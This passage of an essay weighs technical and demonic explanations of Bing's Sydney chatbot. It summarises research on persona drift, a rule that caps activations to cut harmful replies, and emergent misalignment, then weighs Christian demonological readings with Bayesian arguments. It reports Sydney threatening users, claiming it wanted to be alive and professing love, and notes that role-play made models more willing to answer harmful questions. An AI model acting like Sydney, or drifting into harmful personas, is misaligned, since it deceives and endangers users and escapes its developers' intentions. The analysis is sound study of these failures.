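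The drift was less steady than Microsoft's word suggests. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, and only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model's position therefore depended mostly on what the user had just typed, and practical questions could bring the assistant back. This fits the advice about rakes but not Roose's question about programming languages, after which the chatbot went straight back to love. Sydney may have been harder to bring back than these models, as Branwen's guess would predict, but one conversation is too little to tell.

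Moving away from the assistant also made harmful replies more likely. The researchers had models play a role for one turn and then asked a harmful question, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. Distance from the assistant correlated moderately with the rate of harmful replies, at 0.39 to 0.52. The model gave more harmful replies after playing a demon than after playing an angel, even though the two roles were about equally far from the assistant.

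To test whether the drift was causing the harm, Lu and colleagues stopped the activations from moving too far from the assistant. They used this rule:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h stands for the activations at one layer of the model, v for the direction of the Assistant Axis, and ⟨h, v⟩ for how far the activations lie along it. The threshold τ is the lowest position the researchers allow. The rule changes the activations only when they fall below τ, adding just enough of v to bring them back up to it.

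The researchers tried this on Qwen and Llama with 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character willing to do harm. Harmful replies fell by nearly 60 per cent, with no overall loss on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions and emotional intelligence. The researchers also replayed the troubling conversations with the same user messages, so any difference in the replies came from the change inside the model. Qwen now responded cautiously to the user's theories about its awakening instead of encouraging them.

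Other experiments show that training can shift a model's character without anyone intending it. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a model to write computer code with hidden security flaws, and it then gave hostile answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues compared activations before and after this kind of narrow training in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). The training had moved the activations in similar directions on the training examples and on unrelated test questions, which helps explain how narrow training can change a model's answers on other subjects. They also found that some questions were more likely than others to get bad answers, and that activations from before the training could partly predict which ones.

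If Microsoft did fine-tune Sydney quickly on old dialogues, something similar could have given it a worse character than anyone planned. But there is no evidence that Microsoft trained it on bad behaviour, so this explanation is much more speculative than the comparison with persona drift.

All of these experiments explain Sydney by analogy, because OpenAI has never released the model that Bing used and no published study has examined its activations. The models that Lu and colleagues tested were newer and trained differently, and the users in the main drift experiment were simulated. The results show that language models can behave like Sydney for the reasons researchers proposed in 2023. To show that those reasons apply to Sydney, someone would have to run Roose's messages through the original model and measure what changed.

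### Why alignment researchers were worried

Sydney's behaviour had a technical cause, but it was not harmless. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend. Microsoft's intention was on record in the system prompt, which asked for positive, engaging replies, but Sydney threatened some users. Microsoft conceded in a post that the chatbot could answer in "a style we didn't intend".

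In *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, collected screenshots of the chatbot's hostile replies. In one, it told a user it did not care whether they were dead or alive. Hubinger could not be certain that every screenshot was real, but he thought they shared mistakes that would be hard for a person to fake. He was surprised at how badly the fine-tuning had gone, especially because many of the failures seemed either new or worse than ChatGPT's.

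He also raised a "scary hypothesis" that this sort of failure might be harder to remove from more capable models, since Bing's model was apparently larger and more capable than ChatGPT's. Branwen's guess that Microsoft had skipped feedback training is more reassuring. If it is right, Sydney misbehaved because the company left out a known safety step, and the case is little evidence about whether that step would keep working as models improved. It is hard to choose between the two explanations without knowing more about how Sydney was trained.

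Either way, Microsoft had released a chatbot whose behaviour it could not reliably control, and users might believe what it said. Daring Fireball pointed out that a chatbot that tries to talk someone out of a marriage could get better at it through machine learning. Microsoft first responded by limiting conversations to five turns, which made such exchanges much less likely but did not change the model.

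## Can the evidence decide between a demonic and a technical reading?

A Christian could accept everything researchers have found about personas and still ask whether a demon influenced Sydney's replies. Part of that question is a matter of belief, because no chatbot transcript could prove or disprove the Christian teaching that demons exist and seek to harm people. But the claim that Sydney's replies are evidence of a demon is about a particular text, so believers and nonbelievers can both check it.

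### The premises that rest on faith

Readers who don't believe in minds without bodies will reject the premise of Dreher's argument. He can fairly answer that his belief in demons doesn't come from chatbots, so a critic would have to dispute his religious reasons for it. Many Christians also consider the belief compulsory. In a response to Roose's column, The Catholic Weekly noted that the Catechism calls the existence of angels "a truth of faith" and that Catholics reject Satan in their baptismal promises. It also asked whether a spirit might sometimes be answering through the chatbot, but did not offer this as a theory.

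But Christians disagree about what demons are. Dreher calls them fallen angels. Robert Cotton, writing in Mere Orthodoxy, argues that the New Testament does not use "demon" in that sense and that "sprite" or "fairy" comes closer, if we remember how frightening real fairy tales are. A malicious trickster might behave differently from a fallen angel of enormous intelligence, so even a reader who believes in demons doesn't know what sort of message to expect from one.

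Dreher's argument also requires that demons can use physical objects, and his comparisons to a Ouija board and a novel are weak support for that. Older Christian writings support it better. In Patheos, the theologian Anthony Costello points to the demons in Matthew's Gospel that enter a herd of pigs, and quotes the early Christian writer Minucius Felix, who thought that demons lurked in statues, steered the flight of birds and directed the casting of lots. Crisis Magazine's *Unholy Ghost in the Machine?* quotes the Catholic apologist Tom Nash, who says that only people can be possessed but that inanimate objects can be "negatively controlled". If a demon can direct the casting of lots, it should have no special difficulty with a computer. The premise is reasonable for someone who accepts these authorities, but it establishes only that a demon could use a chatbot.

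Whether the evidence can decide also depends on how a demon would act. The essay *demonic possession and artificial intelligence* explains that, for Thomas Aquinas, angels and demons can reach people either by moving matter to make something everyone sees or by acting on one person's imagination. To use the first method on Roose, a demon would have had to change what Microsoft's computers did. With the second, it could have left the computers alone and acted on Roose's imagination as he read, and the program would have produced the whole transcript by itself.

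### Readers who see a being in the transcript

Other Christian writers have gone further than Dreher and read Sydney's words themselves as a sign of something inhuman. In a 2023 essay for the Free Press, Paul Kingsnorth wrote that the transcript gives the impression of "some being struggling to be born". He connected it with AI developers who had told the journalist Ezra Klein that they felt a responsibility to usher a new form of intelligence into the world, and he asked where that intelligence was coming from. He borrowed an image from Rudolf Steiner, founder of the spiritual movement anthroposophy, who in 1919 described the coming incarnation of Ahriman, an ice-cold, calculating spirit of matter and technology. Kingsnorth does not accept Steiner's theology, but he pictures the internet as the nervous system of a body that is coming to life. By 2025 he was arguing that AI is an invocation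 rather than an invention, according to the summary in The Russell Moore Show's *Paul Kingsnorth on the Dark Powers Behind AI* (2025).

In *Hell Is Empty and All the Bots Are Here*, an excerpt from *Pagan America*, Davidson (2024) writes that a reader of the transcript senses "a lurking malevolence". He thinks Sydney was more than the sum of its parts and suggests that AI may be a portal through which a mind, or something like one, could pass. He also cites chatbots that have called themselves fallen angels.

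Both writers rely heavily on how the transcript feels to read, but leave out context that would change that feeling. They present the "I want to be alive" speech as Sydney's answer to a question about what it would do without rules. Neither mentions that Roose had asked it to speak as a Jungian shadow self, or that the chatbot had called its answer an experiment. Costello, who says he has read the whole transcript, does mention the prompts. He considers three explanations for Sydney's creepiness. The first is that a machine passing for human is already a kind of deception, the second is that Roose's prompts drew out the worst of what people have written, and the third is that spirits were at work. He calls the second perhaps "more logical and mundane", though hardly less disturbing.

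Brown explains that the impression of a mind is so strong because evolution has primed people to look for purpose in whatever they interact with, and the programs are trained to respond to people's cues. A reader would therefore sense a mind whether or not one was present.

### What each reading predicts

The two readings are easiest to compare if the demonic one means that a spirit overrode the program and put its own words on the screen, because they then lead to different predictions about the "I want to be alive" reply.

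| What might change | If the program produced the reply by itself | If a spirit overrode the program |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The speech should be much less likely without the request for a shadow self | The spirit could make the speech whatever Roose typed |
| The length of the conversation | Length should matter mainly through the text it adds | Length need not matter |
| The model | Retraining it or altering its activations should change how often it gives such replies | The spirit could speak through the new version too |

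Roose's conversation is a rough test of the prompt's effect, because the chatbot praised its rules before he mentioned Jung and complained about them afterwards. The model was presumably the same throughout, but the text it was responding to had changed. One conversation is not a controlled experiment, and a defender of the demonic reading could say that a deceiver hid its feelings until someone invited it to speak. That is possible, but the demonic reading then predicts the same behaviour as the technical one, so the conversation can't favour it.

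The evidence on conversation length is less helpful. The search results can account for the threat that von Hagen received in a short exchange, but like most explanations of Sydney's behavior, this one came after the event. "Something in the context" can explain a great deal, so it is partly open to the same objection as demons, which can explain anything. The technical explanation differs in that researchers have since tested it on other models, where changing the topic or the activations changed the replies.

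In February 2023, Ben Thompson of Stratechery tried to reproduce the strange conversations by copying other people's prompts. This never seemed to work, and he wondered whether Bing was learning or being updated. He finally succeeded by asking the chatbot what it knew about von Hagen. An unpredictable spirit might produce such a record, but so would a program that picks its words partly by chance and that its owner is busy changing. Lu and colleagues made their models more cautious by limiting the models' activations, and a spirit that could override a program would have no obvious reason to respect such a limit.

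A better test is possible in principle, though no one has published one. If Microsoft still has the original model, a full record of its input, and the random numbers it used to pick each word, engineers could run the calculation again. The program should produce the same words, unless small numerical differences between machines changed the result. If it produced something entirely different, that would be a serious problem for the technical account.

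If Sydney had known something the program had no way of learning, that would also be hard to explain. Sydney showed no such knowledge in the transcript and did not even know Roose's name.

### How much the reply adds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how little a predictable reply can add to the demonic reading:

new odds = old odds × P(reply | spirit) ÷ P(reply | no spirit)

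Here P(reply | spirit) is the probability of such a reply if a spirit was involved, and P(reply | no spirit) is its probability if none was. The numbers below are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose that after Roose's prompts, the program alone had an 80 per cent chance of producing a speech about wanting freedom and life, and that a spirit would have been certain to produce one. The speech then multiplies the odds of a spirit by 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. A sceptic who began with odds of 1 to 100 would move to 1.25 to 100, which raises the probability of a spirit from about 1.0 to 1.2 per cent. Someone who began with even odds would move from 50 to about 56 per cent.

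In this example, the reply can favor the demonic reading by a factor of at most 1.25, because no probability is higher than 1. That figure assumes a demon would certainly make such a speech, but it might prefer to flatter Roose, or to keep quiet and be useful. If a demon would make such a speech only half the time, the factor is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.63, and the reply counts slightly against the demonic reading.

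Roose's prompts explain the declaration of love less well, but it is still weak evidence for a spirit, because people would have discussed whichever tester's conversation contained one. Suppose that only one long conversation in a hundred would contain such a declaration without a spirit, and that every one would with a spirit. In a single conversation picked in advance, a declaration would then be 100 times as likely with a spirit as without one. But among 500 long conversations without a spirit, the chance that at least one contains a declaration is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99 per cent, so we should expect one such conversation to become famous whether or not a spirit was involved.

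### A pattern that may be too specific

Cotton makes the most serious attempt to show that a chatbot's words point to a demon, although he does not discuss Sydney. He describes a pattern he calls the "demon heuristic," in which an entity preaches love and enlightenment, then suddenly turns to mockery and malice. He finds this pattern in accounts of visions under the drug ayahuasca and in ancient writing about idols. Augustine attacked idol worship and the pagan philosopher Iamblichus defended it, yet both described spirits that behave this way. Cotton thinks a Christian might have invented such a story as propaganda, but that a pagan defending idol worship had no reason to.

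Cotton's example from AI is "petertodd", a string of letters to which early GPT models gave bizarre responses. Some were about the devil or the end of humanity, while others were about a gentle goddess named Leilan. The string was a glitch token, a piece of text that appeared too rarely in training for the models to learn how to use it. Cotton concedes that such tokens are likely to pick up strange associations, and that the internet is full of trolling, mythology and stories about AI and demons, but he finds the split between dark and gentle responses too specific to dismiss.

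Sydney would fit his description, since it professed love to Roose and threatened other users. But language models learn from writing like Augustine's books, fairy tales and trip reports, and the more widely people have written about two-faced spirits, the more likely a model is to reproduce them. Cotton's agreement between ancient enemies may be evidence that people in antiquity met something real. It isn't evidence that something real is behind a program trained on the descriptions they left, unless the program produces something those descriptions don't explain.

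### Dreher's own rule

Dreher's rule is to question any seemingly spiritual experience first, so he has reason to be cautious about Sydney. For his book, he relied largely on witnesses whom someone he knew could vouch for, but the only witness here, Roose, rejects the supernatural explanation. Dreher could think Roose is mistaken, as he thinks secular people often are, but he would have no testimony that a spirit was present.

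The rule does not require Dreher to dismiss the possibility. *The Old Magic is Still About*, a review of *Living in Wonder*, praises him for avoiding both gullibility and excessive scepticism, and notes that people can go wrong by obsessing over demons or by ignoring them. His "could be" fits that advice, whereas a confident statement that a demon spoke to Roose would not.

An older Christian test judges an experience by its effects on the person. Gabrielle Thomas, in *Are AI chatbots actually demons in disguise?*, describes how the desert monk Antony applied it to his visions. True visions brought humility, peace and clarity, while demonic ones brought pride, disturbance and confusion. Roose's conversation would fail this test, and so would those in Hill's report. That is a good reason to stop talking to the chatbot, but the effects alone can't identify the cause, since a frightening film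 can also keep someone awake at night.

### A spirit working through ordinary causes

The comparison so far has assumed a spirit that interferes with the program. Dreher's best reply is that a spirit need not interfere. Christians often see God at work in events that have complete natural explanations, such as a recovery after surgery, and a demon might work the same way. Casey Shutt, a pastor in Oklahoma City, grants in Mere Orthodoxy that AI may be simply a tool with no intelligence of its own, but says that a spiritual intelligence could still be using it for "its own diabolical ends". Alcasan's head works like this in Lewis's novel, and Cotton concludes from it that most of the people involved would not notice anything supernatural.

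The reply succeeds as a defence, because even a complete account of the mechanism would not rule out a spirit that worked through it. Anyone who says that Sydney can't have been demonic because researchers can explain it assumes that a spirit would have to leave a gap in the explanation.

But this defence means that the transcript can't count as evidence for a spirit, even though it no longer counts against one. If the program would have written the same words with or without the spirit, both probabilities in the calculation are the same. With the earlier numbers, the factor is 0.8 ÷ 0.8, or 1, so the odds don't change. Davidson therefore can't treat Sydney's malevolence as a clue to a spirit and also say that it would have looked the same without one.

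Shutt argues that deception runs through most fears about AI, from faked essays to false romance, and takes this as a sign of the "Father of Lies", a biblical name for Satan. Yet a program that learns to produce plausible text, with no check on whether it is true, would deceive people without demonic help. He also points out that people who build AI report nightmares and vertigo, while people who build electric cars do not. But he quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's founders, as fearing that AI systems might take over, and that fear could be enough to explain the nightmares. Shutt himself says that none of this is enough on its own to show dark powers at work, and that it supports Kingsnorth only in combination with the Bible. He expects nobody to learn whether Kingsnorth is right until the end of time.

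His biblical argument is about the builders. He reads the Tower of Babel as an attempt to gain glory and security without God, and believes that demonic powers stand behind such projects. Cotton similarly worries less about the machine than about the appetites of the people making it and the demons that control those appetites. If so, the demons influenced the builders long before Roose talked to Sydney, and his transcript is the wrong place to look for evidence of that influence.

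The remaining disagreement is about what to believe when the evidence is neutral. A naturalist will leave out a spirit that makes no difference to what anyone observes. A Christian can reply that Christians already believe in demons and are not inventing them to explain a chatbot. That is fair, but believing that a demon was involved in a particular conversation in February 2023 still requires a reason beyond the belief that demons exist.

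### Christians who look at the user instead

Several Christian writers avoid this problem by asking what chatbots do to people. An essay in First Things bases its argument on Augustine's account of ancient divination, in which diviners looked for messages in animal entrails and the flight of birds. The signs meant nothing, but the diviners' hidden vices led them to see revelations there, and demons encouraged the mistake. The essay applies this to ChatGPT, which it says has no mind, soul or intention. In its view, users supply the attention and the interpretation, and the "spirit" they sense reflects their own appetites.

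The Catholic theologian Thomas Harmon sets out Augustine's theory more fully in The American Mind's *Spirits of the Cloud* (2023). In this theory, the old signs had value only because people wrote them down and treated them as signs, so the same sign could mean different things to different people. Demons then, according to the theory, arranged for each person to see what he already expected. Harmon compares this to online algorithms, which learn what holds a person's attention, show more of it, and so gradually change what the person notices.

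Augustine believed that real demons took part, but he expected the message to match what the person already wanted. On his account, the content of a message is therefore nearly useless for detecting a demon. Sydney's tendency to echo Roose's suggestions fits Augustine's demons and a language model equally well.

Thomas uses early Christian demonology as an analogy. Athanasius, Evagrius and Augustine described demons that worked by illusion rather than force, and she thinks chatbots work in a strikingly similar way when they write confident falsehoods or offer companionship that leads to harm. She says the chatbots' illusions are "not necessarily demonic in themselves", and judges an illusion by whether it leads a person towards reality or traps them in deception. She recommends fasting from chatbots and patiently checking what they write.

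*on brainworms*, an essay by a Christian writer, suggests that something demon-like may exist in language itself. Certain words, images and ideas tend to occur together, and these clusters, conscious or not, can take hold of people and spread through them much as demons supposedly do. On this view, a chatbot reveals something already in human writing. This is close to Dreher's functional claim, and it would explain why Leilan and Sydney seem familiar without requiring a spirit in either.

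Addison Hodges Hart (2025) stays closer to Dreher in *Ouija on steroids*, written for an Orthodox newsletter. He does not dismiss the idea that spiritual forces may become involved with AI, and he believes that some people's experiments with Ouija boards have turned into something menacing. But he rejects "satanic panic" and denies that AI on a limited, regulated scale is a portal to the demonic. He worries that AI can disturb minds, and he thinks this also affects the spiritual side of human nature. Since he expects no restraint from companies that profit from AI, he says users will have to restrain themselves.

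Brown is less interested in whether the demons are real, but he thinks asking the question could help people who already believe in a world full of spirits remember that some spirits are malevolent deceivers. He compares the user of a flattering chatbot to "a little Stalin", who never hears anything unwelcome, and adds that such flattery is bad for people even if no malevolent intelligence is behind it.
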